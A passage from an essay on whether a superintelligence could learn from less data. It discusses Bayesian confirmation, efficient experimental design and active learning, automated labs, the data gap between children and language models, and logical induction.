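*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) replies that Glymour considered only one hypothesis and misread the probabilities. A Bayesian should ask how probable the evidence would be under each rival theory if nobody had yet observed it. Suppose someone who trusts Newton's law allows for unseen matter near the Sun, which might add anything from 0 to 100 arcseconds. The observed value then has a probability of about 1 in 100. Einstein's theory predicts it almost exactly, so the likelihood ratio is about 100,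 or between six and seven bits.

The reply works, subject to the same paper's caution that someone who builds a theory to fit known facts can easily overestimate how well it predicts them. Einstein's final theory had no adjustable number he could have tuned to Mercury, and his 1913 equations had given only 18 arcseconds.

But Einstein's confidence rose in November 1915, although the astronomical data had not changed. Garber attributes this to Einstein's discovery that month that his theory implied the 43 arcseconds. The ideal Bayesian could never have learned this, because the rules require it to be certain of every logical truth from the start. Garber calls this requirement absurd. He argues that not knowing the smallest prime number above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many books the Library of Congress holds.

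Garber proposes letting a reasoner be uncertain about whether a theory implies the evidence. Colin Howson rejects this repair and argues that ordinary Bayesian methods can already handle old evidence. *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (2022) concludes that there is no agreed solution to the wider problem. The usual repair lets a reasoner be unsure whether one statement follows from another, but it still requires certainty about the simplest kind of logical truth, such as "it will rain or it won't", however long and complicated the statement is.

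This gap is serious for claims about superintelligence. Gauss found Ceres using a law and observations that other astronomers also had, and he added the calculation. The ideal Bayesian would have known the orbit at once, without calculating it. The ideal therefore doesn't help decide which of countless possible calculations to do first, which is how a real reasoner gets more out of old data. Logical induction, a more recent theory, does assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved.

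### Who checks the calculation?

Yudkowsky himself explains why scientists might refuse to let a Bayesian calculation settle a dispute. In *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality* (2008), he describes science as a system for getting reliable results from unreliable people. In this system, scientists stubbornly attached to their own theories can win credit only by making new predictions that others can test and repeat, much as under Strevens's iron rule.

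When someone has to judge the probabilities in a calculation, bias can enter at each judgement. Suppose a scientist weighs ten pieces of evidence and judges each to be twice as favourable to her own theory as it really is. Together, these errors multiply the odds by 1,024, so a theory that deserves odds of 1 to 100 ends up at about 10 to 1. In a later discussion of the essay, one reader asked how anyone could make sure that such a calculation wasn't just another form of armchair reasoning.

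Yudkowsky's favourite example is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in its own branch of the universe. He holds that Bayesian reasoning clearly favours it. No experiment has distinguished it from the standard account, so the likelihood ratio between them is one. His conclusion comes from his prior, which favours many-worlds as the simpler theory, and many physicists who know the same facts disagree.

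A superintelligence might be much less biased than a human scientist, but people would still need a reason to believe that. Successful public predictions could give them one, because people can check a prediction even if they can't follow the reasoning behind it.

Medicine now combines the two approaches. Under the FDA's draft guidance, a company that uses Bayesian methods to show that its drug works should define success in advance and justify its prior. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) adds that the company should work out beforehand how the design would perform, often by simulating many trials, and let the regulator inspect its computations. These steps let a company use prior knowledge but make it harder to choose a convenient prior after seeing the results.

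### A principle in use since the eighteenth century

Bayes's rule can't be the undiscovered principle, because it was published in 1763 and drug companies, pollsters and astronomers use it routinely. It might once have counted as a neglected principle, since statisticians could seldom apply it to complicated problems until the 1990s, when cheap computers made random sampling from posteriors practical. They have now used it widely for about thirty years, and the savings in data have been useful but limited by how much was already known about similar cases. In the worked example, using the adult trials' results meant that 25 fewer children were needed, but the adult trials still had to be run.

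Bayesian scientists still lack good priors for unfamiliar questions, hypotheses that nobody has thought of, and practical ways to calculate. More computing power would help with the calculations. A good prior usually comes from earlier data on related cases. A new principle would help most with inventing hypotheses, because scientists can apply Bayes's rule to a hypothesis only after someone has proposed it.

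## How much data can be saved by choosing experiments well?

Bayes's rule applies once the data are in. The choice of which observations to make comes earlier, and someone who chooses well can sometimes learn as much from ten observations as someone else learns from a thousand. Choosing observations well is the clearest case of a principle that reduces the data needed by a factor we can calculate.

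### Eight objects on one balance

Suppose a chemist wants to weigh two objects, A and B, on a two-pan balance with a typical random error of one gram. Weighing each object alone gives each weight to within about a gram. The chemist could instead put both objects in the left pan, which gives A + B, and then put them in opposite pans, which gives A − B. Half the sum of the two readings is A, and half the difference is B. Each weighing now provides information about both objects, and the errors partly cancel, so the typical error in each weight falls to 0.71 grams with the same number of weighings.

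The statistician Harold Hotelling extended this idea in the 1940s. The schedule for eight objects below is from *An elegant design due to Hotelling* (2006), a set of University of Toronto lecture notes.

| Weighing | Left pan | Right pan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | empty |
| 2 | 1 2 3 8 | 4 5 6 7 |
| 3 | 1 4 5 8 | 2 3 6 7 |
| 4 | 1 6 7 8 | 2 3 4 5 |
| 5 | 2 4 6 8 | 1 3 5 7 |
| 6 | 2 5 7 8 | 1 3 4 6 |
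| 7 | 3 4 7 8 | 1 2 5 6 |
| 8 | 3 5 6 8 | 1 2 4 7 |

To find the weight of object 1, the chemist adds the four readings with it on the left, subtracts the four with it on the right, and divides by eight. The other seven objects cancel out. If a single weighing has variance σ² (the square of its typical error), each estimate has variance σ²/8, so a typical error of one gram falls to about 0.35 grams. Weighing the objects one at a time would take eight weighings of each, or 64 in all, to get the same precision. The saving grows with the number of objects. For a hundred objects, 100 combined weighings give the same precision as 10,000 single ones.

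The saving depends on the instrument. Mood calculated that using a balance with one pan instead of two makes the variance about four times as large, which removes most of the advantage for eight objects (*On Hotelling's Weighing Problem*, 1946). The balance must also be as accurate with a heavy load as with a light one. If its error grew in proportion to the load, weighing eight similar objects together would give errors nearly three times as large as weighing them one at a time.

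Researchers use the same schedule to test several factors at once. A farmer with eight fields and seven fertiliser ingredients can read "left" as "include this ingredient" and "right" as "leave it out", ignoring object 8. This works well if the effects add up, as weights do. But suppose that ingredients 1 and 2 raise the yield by four tonnes when used together and do nothing separately, and that the other ingredients have no effect. The farmer would then calculate that ingredients 1, 2 and 3 each add two tonnes. Ingredient 3 appears to help because the schedule includes it in exactly the fields where 1 and 2 are both present or both absent.

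More fields would reveal the mistake, but if any combination of ingredients might have its own special effect, the farmer has to try all 128 combinations. With twenty ingredients, there are about a million.

### Ten tests instead of a thousand

The weighing schedule is fixed in advance. An experimenter who can see each result before choosing the next test can sometimes save much more.

Suppose a glue sets above some temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, and a manufacturer wants to know that temperature to within 0.1 degrees. With about 1,000 tests at random temperatures, the nearest tests on either side of the threshold will typically be about 0.1 degrees away from it. If the manufacturer instead starts at 50 degrees and always tests the middle of the remaining range, ten tests are enough, because halving 100 degrees ten times leaves less than 0.1. Making the answer a thousand times as precise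 takes ten more chosen tests, or about a million random ones.

Computer scientists call this *active learning*. Each chosen test provides a full bit of information because both results are equally likely. Most random tests provide almost no information because earlier results already show whether the glue will set.

Dasgupta proved in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that small changes to the problem can remove the saving. Suppose the glue sets only within a window 0.1 degrees wide. Each failed test rules out only a small part of the range, so the manufacturer will need about 500 tests on average just to find the window, however well they choose them. If the window is 10 degrees wide, ten evenly spaced tests are enough to hit it, and seven more find each edge. Searching for a drug among a million compounds is usually more like looking for the narrow window.

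In another of Dasgupta's examples, a few unusual cases make a hard problem easy, because testing one of them rules out about half of the remaining hypotheses. To find them, the learner has to search an enormous pool of untested cases. A superintelligence might be especially good at this, since the search takes computation but no extra experiments.

Wrong answers make any search longer. *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (2013) shows that picking the correct one of M possibilities takes roughly (log₂ M) / C questions, where C is the number of bits each answer provides. The table applies this formula to 1,000 possibilities and leaves out the extra questions needed to be very sure of the result.

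| Share of answers that are wrong | Bits per answer | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 |
| 10 per cent | 0.53 | 19 |
| 25 per cent | 0.19 | 53 |
| 40 per cent | 0.029 | 343 |

Wrong answers also affect random tests, so choosing tests still helps a great deal if errors are equally common everywhere. But errors are often more common near the threshold, where most of the search's tests are done. Glue very close to its threshold may set one day and fail the next.

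*A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) deals with a harder case, in which errors can fall anywhere and no rule under consideration fits all the answers. If the best rule is wrong in a fraction η of cases, and the learner wants an error rate within ε of that, the number of chosen tests can grow as η²/ε², compared with η/ε² for random ones. With an η of 10 per cent and an ε of 0.1 per cent, that is on the order of 10,000 tests instead of 100,000, but still far more than the handful that can be enough when a rule fits all the answers.

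Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, avoids part of this problem by letting the learner decline to answer uncertain cases for a small penalty. The learner then stops testing the noisiest cases, which restores the very large savings. This is useful for sorting documents, where a person can handle the cases the learner declines, but it doesn't help a physicist who wants to know exactly where the threshold is.

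### Scoring an experiment before running it

Most experiments have more than two possible results, and some results are likelier than others. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a general score for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. It uses *entropy*, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. Eight equally likely causes have an entropy of three bits. The score of an experiment x is its *expected information gain*:

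EIG(x) = H(beliefs now) − average of H(beliefs after seeing the result of x)

The average weights each possible result by how probable the experimenter thinks it is. For the mechanic with eight possible faults, a test that separates four faults from the other four scores one bit. A test that separates one fault from the other seven scores 0.54 bits, because it will probably rule out only one fault.

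The experimenter scores each available experiment, runs the one with the highest score, updates the probabilities with Bayes's rule, and repeats. This method is called *Bayesian experimental design*, and halving the temperature range is a special case of it.

Scoring one experiment takes a lot of computing because the calculation contains a second calculation. A computer usually has to simulate many possible results, then run many more simulations to work out new beliefs for each. A thousand results with a thousand simulations each means a million simulations for one candidate experiment. According to *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023), halving the error in the score takes eight times as much computing with the usual method. Halving the error in an ordinary average would take only four times as much.

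Choosing the best next experiment can also be short-sighted. Reading an empty scale gives no information about an object's weight, so it scores zero, but it can reveal an offset that would distort every later weighing. Newer methods address both problems by training a neural network on simulated experiments beforehand. The network learns to plan several steps ahead and can then pick each experiment almost instantly.

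Rainforth and colleagues say scientists have made only modest use of Bayesian experimental design, which they attribute to the computation it requires, a lack of expertise and old disputes over Bayesian statistics. Most researchers left this principle unused for decades after it was discovered, as they had with randomisation.

### Efficiently collecting the wrong data

The score can be misleading if the model behind it is wrong. Suppose a grower assumes that plant height changes in a straight line with the dose of a nutrient. The two extreme doses are always the most informative for measuring a straight line, so the grower tests only zero and the maximum. If plants grow best at a middle dose and equally badly at both ends, the grower will become increasingly confident that the nutrient does nothing, whereas random doses would have revealed the peak.

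*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) points out that a wrong model harms both the choice of data and their interpretation. As well as informative tests, its method favours tests that resemble the cases the model will later predict, and tests likely to push the model's predictions against the direction of its existing error. This worked better in their experiments than seeking information alone, but a researcher must first estimate the direction of an unknown error.

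*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of experiment as a game against an opponent who may distort the model by a limited amount. The solution is to discount the evidence, so that with a discount of one half, ten bits count as five. Before seeing the data, the experimenter has to decide how far to trust the model, and someone who trusts it very little will expect to learn almost nothing from any experiment.

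A third approach is to keep adding models as results come in. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026), a language model proposes new kinds of model, and the program then picks the experiment that best distinguishes between those that fit the results so far. This addresses the most serious weakness of Bayesian inference, that the right hypothesis may not be among those considered, but only if the language model can propose it.

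### What watching cannot settle

Some experiments provide information that no amount of watching could. Suppose a survey of sleep and anxiety finds this pattern:

| | Anxious | Not anxious |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeps badly | 40 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Sleeps well | 10 per cent | 40 per cent |

A *causal graph* is a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. Two simple graphs fit this table:

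- Bad sleep → anxiety
- Anxiety → bad sleep

In the first graph, half of people sleep badly for reasons other than anxiety, and bad sleep raises the chance of anxiety from 20 to 80 per cent. In the second, half of people are anxious for reasons other than bad sleep, and anxiety raises the chance of bad sleep from 20 to 80 per cent. Both graphs imply the same table of probabilities, so no survey could distinguish them, however many people answered it.

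Now suppose researchers pick people at random and wake them repeatedly at night. If bad sleep causes anxiety, 80 per cent should be anxious. If anxiety causes bad sleep, waking people has no effect on anxiety, and the usual 50 per cent should be anxious. Each person provides about 0.3 bits on average, so about 35 people are enough for ten bits.

A third graph, in which stress causes both problems, also predicts 50 per cent. To distinguish it from the second graph, researchers would have to treat the anxiety and see whether sleep improves.

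Passively observing static data can reveal some causal directions. For example, if two things are unrelated in general but correlated among cases where a third is present, the third is probably an effect of both. Duraisamy argues that nobody can learn what interventions do from such data, which is true of the survey but too strong as a general rule. The scientific literature also contains the results of millions of past interventions. An AI system that reads it can use those results, and needs a new experiment only when nobody has made the relevant change.

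### Do some fields move faster because they choose better?

John Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, thought that some sciences progress much faster than others because their researchers choose experiments well. In *Strong Inference* (1964), he advised scientists to list several rival hypotheses, devise an experiment in which every possible result would rule out at least one of them, carry it out cleanly, and repeat with the hypotheses that remained. He credited the then-recent successes of molecular biology and particle physics to researchers who did this systematically. He also suggested asking of any theory what experiment could disprove it.

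Platt's method resembles Lindley's without the probabilities. Platt's advice is sound, but his evidence for it was weak. He picked successful fields and described how their leaders worked, without checking whether slower fields used the method less. William O'Donohue and Jeffrey Buchanan made this criticism in *The Weaknesses of Strong Inference* (2001), and added that scientists can never know they have listed every alternative. Faster experiments are also a simpler explanation for the difference in speed. Bacteria can divide every twenty minutes, so a molecular biologist can finish an experiment overnight and start another. A field with quick, clean experiments would progress fast under almost any method, and its scientists would also find it easy to exclude hypotheses.

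E. M. Hafner and Susan Presswood (1965) examined one of Platt's own fields, particle physics, and found that its history didn't follow his scheme. In the 1950s an experiment on radioactive helium seemed to exclude the theory of the weak nuclear force that turned out to be correct. Theorists proposed it anyway, and the experiment proved to be wrong. Similarly, the Arctic scurvy cases seemed to rule out citrus only because nobody knew the lime juice was weak. An experiment can exclude a hypothesis only if the experimenter's other assumptions are correct.

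### Savings in automated laboratories

Self-driving labs, in which software picks each experiment and machines carry it out, provide better evidence because researchers can run the same search with and without a method for choosing experiments. Most are used to find the best recipe for a material. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compiles 33 measurements of how much these methods reduced the number of experiments needed to reach a given result. The median reduction was sixfold, and the range was 1.3-fold to 100-fold.

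| Task | Compared with | Times fewer experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Making a conductive film at low temperature | Random choice | 100 |
| Designing a tough structure | A grid of 600 designs, each tested three times | 18 or 56 |
| Finding catalysts (best methods) | Random choice | 10 |
| Finding the best synthesis temperature | Human experimenters | 1.3 |

These figures should be read with some caution. Only seven of the 33 come from new physical experiments. The rest, including the factor of 100, come from simulations or from replaying old data. Most of the comparisons are with choosing experiments at random, which a competent chemist wouldn't do. The tough structure has two figures because the saving depends on whether the target was the best result from the grid or the best from the software.

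In a fairer contest, 50 expert chemists and a program each tried to improve the yield of a reaction, using results that a laboratory had already recorded. The chemists' yields were 15 per cent higher than the program's over the first five experiments, presumably because of their knowledge of chemistry. The program had overtaken them on average by the fifteenth experiment, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

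Adesiji and colleagues found that savings tended to rise with the number of variables, up to the ten in their largest examples. This is consistent with the fertiliser problem, because extra variables hurt a random search more than a guided one, as long as similar recipes give similar results. Software can then use the recipes already tested to estimate how similar ones will perform. In simulations, sharper peaks took more experiments to find, and noise made the most complicated searches much longer. The improvement in results over random choice was largest after 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then shrank, because a random search eventually finds good recipes too.

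Recent results for AI are in the same range or lower. In *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026), guided searches were expected to find a material 1.8 to 2 times as good as random sampling would after 100 rounds, though this measures the quality of the material rather than the number of experiments saved. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested a model trained to simulate the results of biological experiments it had not seen. When the model chose experiments by expected information gain, it needed 30 to 40 per cent fewer than random choice did to reach a given level of belief in the right conclusion. It did slightly better than Claude Opus 5 prompted to choose experiments, but on one of the datasets the best methods were statistically tied.

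A saving of 30 to 40 per cent is useful, but much smaller than the hundredfold saving in the glue example. Biological experiments seldom divide the remaining hypotheses in half, and the model's predictions of their results are imperfect. A superintelligence that predicted results more accurately could presumably choose better experiments. Some newer systems, which ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes as AI Scientists, also propose the hypotheses they test.

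### When each answer takes a year

The largest savings require the experimenter to wait for each result before choosing the next test. If the glue took a year to set, ten chosen tests in a row would take ten years. A manufacturer could instead run a thousand tests at once and finish in one year. A compromise is to run 31 evenly spaced tests, which divide the range into 32 parts, and then another 31 within the right part. This narrows the answer to 1/1,024 of the range with 62 tests in two years.

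| Rounds | Tests in each round | Total tests | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Going from one round to two saves 938 tests and adds a year, while going from three rounds to ten saves only 17 tests and adds seven years. A superintelligence that wanted results quickly would therefore often use more data than the minimum. Duraisamy notes that a single experiment to find a protein's structure by crystallography can take months and cost thousands of dollars, so both the number of tests and the time they take matter in practice.

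Scientists can't repeat some events. In 1987 detectors recorded about two dozen neutrinos, particles that barely interact with matter, from a star that had exploded in a neighbouring galaxy. Physicists have since built much better detectors and know what they want to measure, but they have to wait for another star to explode nearby.

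## Are there principles of inference still to be found?

Bayes's rule and Lindley's score for experiments have been available for decades or longer, so scientists who want more from them only have to use them. The claim that some important principle is still undiscovered is bolder, and the main evidence for it comes from comparing machines with children.

### A child and a language model

Children learn their first language from fewer than 100 million words. Large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts the gap higher. Patel estimates that someone who takes in 2,000 words an hour reaches about 200 million by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds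 of trillions of tokens, which is 50,000 to a million or more times as much.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the models also learn dozens of languages, several branches of law and most of organic chemistry. But the gap appears in narrower skills too. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel says that even if all of childhood counts as preparation, the teenager has used a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the data that Waymo and Tesla needed for their self-driving cars.

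Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, thinks people learn by a better method than models do. He says in an interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does well, and probably has the better career.

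Sutskever infers that people may have "just better machine learning, period", because they learn to write software quickly and reliably even though their ancestors never did it. He accepts that evolution could explain why people see and move so well, since their ancestors needed those skills for hundreds of millions of years. He has ideas about the principle behind human learning but says he can't discuss them, so outsiders can't assess them. He also allows that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make the human method harder to copy.

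The argument from recent skills is weaker than it sounds, because people designed mathematics and programming for other people to learn, so these new skills can still rely on old abilities. Mathematicians kept the notations that students could follow, and programmers built their languages out of words, lists and instructions.

The usual reply to Sutskever is that evolution and the senses supplied people with far more data than a count of words suggests. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained model. It has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes (he says 3 gigabytes), whereas a leading model takes up terabytes. He thinks evolution found good settings for learning, and people still do the learning during their lives. That is plausible, but even a short rule can take a very long search to find, and evolution's search involved countless animals. If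 the rule people inherit is short, researchers might find it without repeating that search, which is probably the best reason to hope for a new principle.

Patel estimates that sight and hearing raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which shrinks the gap to about a thousandfold. He argues that the extra data can't matter much, because blind people and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. But both groups still get data from their other senses.

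Experiments with video games indicate more directly how much prior knowledge helps. Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) found that people needed about two minutes to finish a simple game. When the researchers changed its appearance so that players could no longer recognise familiar things such as ladders, players needed more than 20 minutes. Pedro Tsividis and colleagues (2021), by contrast, added general ideas about objects, physics, agents and goals to a program, which learned 90 games about as efficiently as people do. In these games, at least, much of the human advantage seems to come from prior knowledge.

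The gap in data efficiency between children and models is also no evidence of a principle that would take anyone beyond human efficiency. Human scientists already have whatever makes children learn so quickly, and they still need clinical trials and particle accelerators. A machine with the same ability would catch up with people. It might then overtake them by reading every paper ever published, but it would be doing so by using more data.

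### Getting more from the same text

Larger models learn more from each word, but size alone can't close the gap. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted this formula to models of many sizes:

prediction error = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer splits a computing budget optimally between model size and data, the N term is about 0.82 times the D term. An infinitely large model would have no N term, so the D term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the total, and the developer could use about a ninth of the data. Patel concludes that people "are on a different scaling curve altogether".

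But the formula describes only one way of training. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a model could do with unlimited computing but only 200 million tokens, about as many as Patel's adult has encountered. Their question was practical because, by the estimates they cite, each year web text grows by 3 per cent while the computing used for training grows fourfold.

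The obvious way to use more computing power is to train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text, but that the benefit then drops off quickly. When Kim and colleagues used too many passes or too large a model, the model started to memorise the text and got worse at predicting anything else.

They fixed this with *weight decay*, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, at up to 30 times the usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions (*ensembling*). They estimate that with infinitely large ensembles of infinitely large models, the new recipe would need 5.17 times less data than the standard one. In practice, a single model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement.

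| Method | Times less data | What else it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 5.2 | Unlimited computing |
| Ensembling and repetition, on mathematical text | 17.5 | Models that had already trained on other text |
| Rewriting each document 32 times | 1.5 | Another model to do the writing |
| Inserting reasoning between the parts of each document | 1.8 | Another model to do the writing |

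The last two rows come from Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. The model that wrote the extra text had been trained on trillions of tokens, so some of the saving may come from that data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues argue that this isn't the whole explanation, because the extra text helped more capable student models even more.

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest, limits entrants to training on 10 million or 100 million words. Warstadt and colleagues report that the winning entries in the first year, 2023, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. However, the contest focuses on grammar, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains. A model can learn grammar from the number of words a child encounters, but nobody could learn medicine from those words. The 2026 contest adds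 a track in English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026), which should help to show whether the winning methods suit language in general or mainly English.

None of the savings in the table needed a new principle of inference. Weight decay amounts to a prior belief that most parameters are small, and averaging several models resembles the way a Bayesian averages over hypotheses. Statisticians have used both ideas for decades. Here again, known principles went largely unused, because developers training language models had plenty of new text. Savings of five or even seventeen times still leave most of a thousandfold gap unexplained.

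### Practice on invented data

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained a model on no natural data. Two neural networks start with random settings. One, the generator, writes short programs in a language that can express any computation. The other, the learner, is trained to predict the bytes those programs print.

The researchers rewarded the generator for writing programs that would change the learner's parameters in a similar direction to its recent training. This favours material that the learner hasn't mastered but can now learn. They had first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard for the learner to predict, but random bytes are the hardest to predict and contain nothing to learn.

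With more computing power, the learner got steadily better at predicting English text, images, speech and melodies that it had never trained on. It improved much more slowly when the researchers drew programs at random and favoured short ones, as Solomonoff induction does. The researchers used some natural text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so the learner did get a little information about the real world.

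Cowsik and colleagues think the learner picks up patterns such as copying and nesting, which appear in many kinds of data. If they are right, computation alone can produce part of a good inductive bias, and a general principle could save some data in almost any field. But they haven't shown how much natural data the learner would save by practicing on invented programs. Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that the method can't teach facts about the world. For example, a learner couldn't discover from invented programs that lemons cure scurvy.

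*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a related method in which every training sequence comes from a new artificial language. To predict the next symbol well, the model has to infer the language from the symbols so far. The best possible predictor would do this by Bayesian inference over all the languages, and training pushes the model towards that predictor. The researchers designed the range of languages themselves, so the model's bias depends on their judgement about which patterns are worth preparing for.

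### A market in unproved statements

Logical induction is a good example of a newly found principle of inference. A perfect Bayesian has to be certain of every logical truth, so it would already know the 87,653rd digit of π, but real reasoners are unsure of the digit until they calculate it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a way to assign sensible probabilities to the possible digits before doing the calculation.

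They treat a probability as a price. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 50 per cent means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-prover keeps adding to the list of proved statements. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, give a compact version of the rule that the prices must obey. Roughly:

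No trader with a fast strategy and a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits.

"Fast" means the time needed to work out the trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

Suppose a program prints a single number and nobody has run it yet. The share for "it prints 0" costs 70 cents and the share for "it prints 1" costs 60 cents. A trader who sells one of each collects $1.30 and pays out at most $1, because the two statements can't both be true, so the trader makes at least 30 cents without knowing what the program prints. If this mispricing kept recurring with other programs, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so the prices of such pairs must eventually add up to about $1 or less.

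The same reasoning applies to the digits of π. If the share for "this digit is a 7" kept selling at 15 cents for later and later digits, a trader who sold every share would gain about 5 cents on each. So the price has to settle near 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that satisfies the rule. It combines more and more trading strategies into one trader with a limited budget. Each day it searches for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing, however the open questions turn out.

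They proved that several useful properties follow:

- The prices pick up patterns among mathematical statements, often long before the theorem-prover reaches them.
- In the limit, the prices are consistent with logic.
- The reasoner learns what its own beliefs are and trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones.
- With enough time to think, it does at least as well as Solomonoff induction at predicting sequences.

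Mathematicians can neither prove nor disprove some statements from a given set of axioms. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how the method of Garrabrant and colleagues, which it calls the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty, handles such statements. In a betting market that paid out only when a proof appeared, shares in such a statement and in its negation would both be worthless. The method instead values shares across all the situations that the theorems proved so far still allow. One share in the statement and one in its negation are then worth $1 together, even if neither is ever proved.

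"Logical Induction" calls its own algorithm "ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power and has no way of selecting which questions to work on. Its guarantees hold only eventually, with weak limits on how long that takes, so the prices could be absurd for the first trillion days without breaking the rule.

So at least one significant principle of inference remained undiscovered until 2016, and researchers found it without any new observations. It also provides a way to carry out Garber's answer to Glymour's problem of old evidence. A logical inductor can assign a probability to the claim that Einstein's equations imply the extra 43 arcseconds in Mercury's orbit, then revise that probability after doing the calculation. But a scientist with many old records mostly needs to know which calculation to try next, and logical induction doesn't help with that.

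### Can compression produce a new theory?

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) distinguished three forms of inference. Scurvy provides an example of each.

| Form | What the reasoner knows | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | People who get no vitamin C develop scurvy, and this crew gets none | This crew will develop scurvy |
| Induction | Crew after crew without vitamin C has developed scurvy | People who get no vitamin C develop scurvy |
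| Abduction | Vitamin C prevents scurvy, but this crew has scurvy despite drinking lime juice | The juice may have lost its vitamin C |

Abduction can also mean proposing a new rule, as when someone first guessed that food contains vitamins. Bayesian methods have no way to invent hypotheses, so a reliable procedure for doing this would be the most valuable principle anyone could find.

In a 2008 paper, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed treating discovery as a search for better compression. For example, an ellipse and a few numbers can replace most of a long table of where a planet appears each night. Schmidhuber's ideal scientist seeks out data that it is learning to compress, and loses interest in data that are already predictable or too random to compress. Cowsik and colleagues reward their generator on much the same basis.

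In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that compression cannot explain the discovery of general relativity. He points out that when Einstein started work on a replacement, Newton's law of gravity fitted every known observation except Mercury's orbit. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce. It might well have kept Newton's law and proposed an unseen planet, as astronomers did.

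Compression can also apply to theories, not just measurements. Before general relativity, physicists described electromagnetism as fields and gravity as a force acting instantly at a distance, and the two accounts did not fit together. One framework for both might be shorter than two separate theories and a patch to reconcile them. Zahavy considers this defence and replies that general relativity looked simple only once it was finished, after years of more complicated attempts. That is a good reason to doubt that a program could find such a theory by shortening its description a little at a time, but we could still use compression to judge theories that someone has already proposed.

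Zahavy goes too far in calling language models "structurally incapable" of abduction. The argument rests mostly on one historical case, and AI systems have since produced mathematical constructions that surprised experts. Zahavy proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds for running thought experiments. This could help, but developers would have to train the simulator on a lot of data or build in physics that people already know. Neither would obviously reduce the total data needed.

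In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) complain more broadly that AI in physics has developed in the opposite direction to human physics. Early programs, such as BACON, looked for equations that fitted the data. The best-known recent successes, such as AlphaFold for the shapes of proteins and GraphCast for the weather, make excellent predictions without stating any law. Human physics progressed from the calendars of ancient astronomers to Kepler's formulas and then to Newton's principles. As of July 2026, Shalyt and colleagues knew of no AI system that had successfully introduced a new principle or mathematical framework in physics.

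They attribute this partly to what developers choose to reward. Another obstacle is that it's easy to produce new ideas but hard to judge which are worth years of work. Physicists rarely write down how they make that judgement, so a model has little to learn it from.

This trend matters for data efficiency because prediction without theory usually takes a lot of data. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures, which experimenters had spent decades working out. Shalyt and colleagues cite evidence that models with physical laws built in need less training data and work better on unfamiliar cases. But they don't expect simple laws everywhere. An astronomer can calculate a planet's orbit without knowing about its atoms, but in much of chemistry and biology, events at different scales affect one another, so there may be no short theory of protein folding for a superintelligence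 to find.

### Why does bismuth behave better than wax?

The philosopher John Norton makes the strongest case that no universal principle of inference exists. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), he compares two arguments:

- Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
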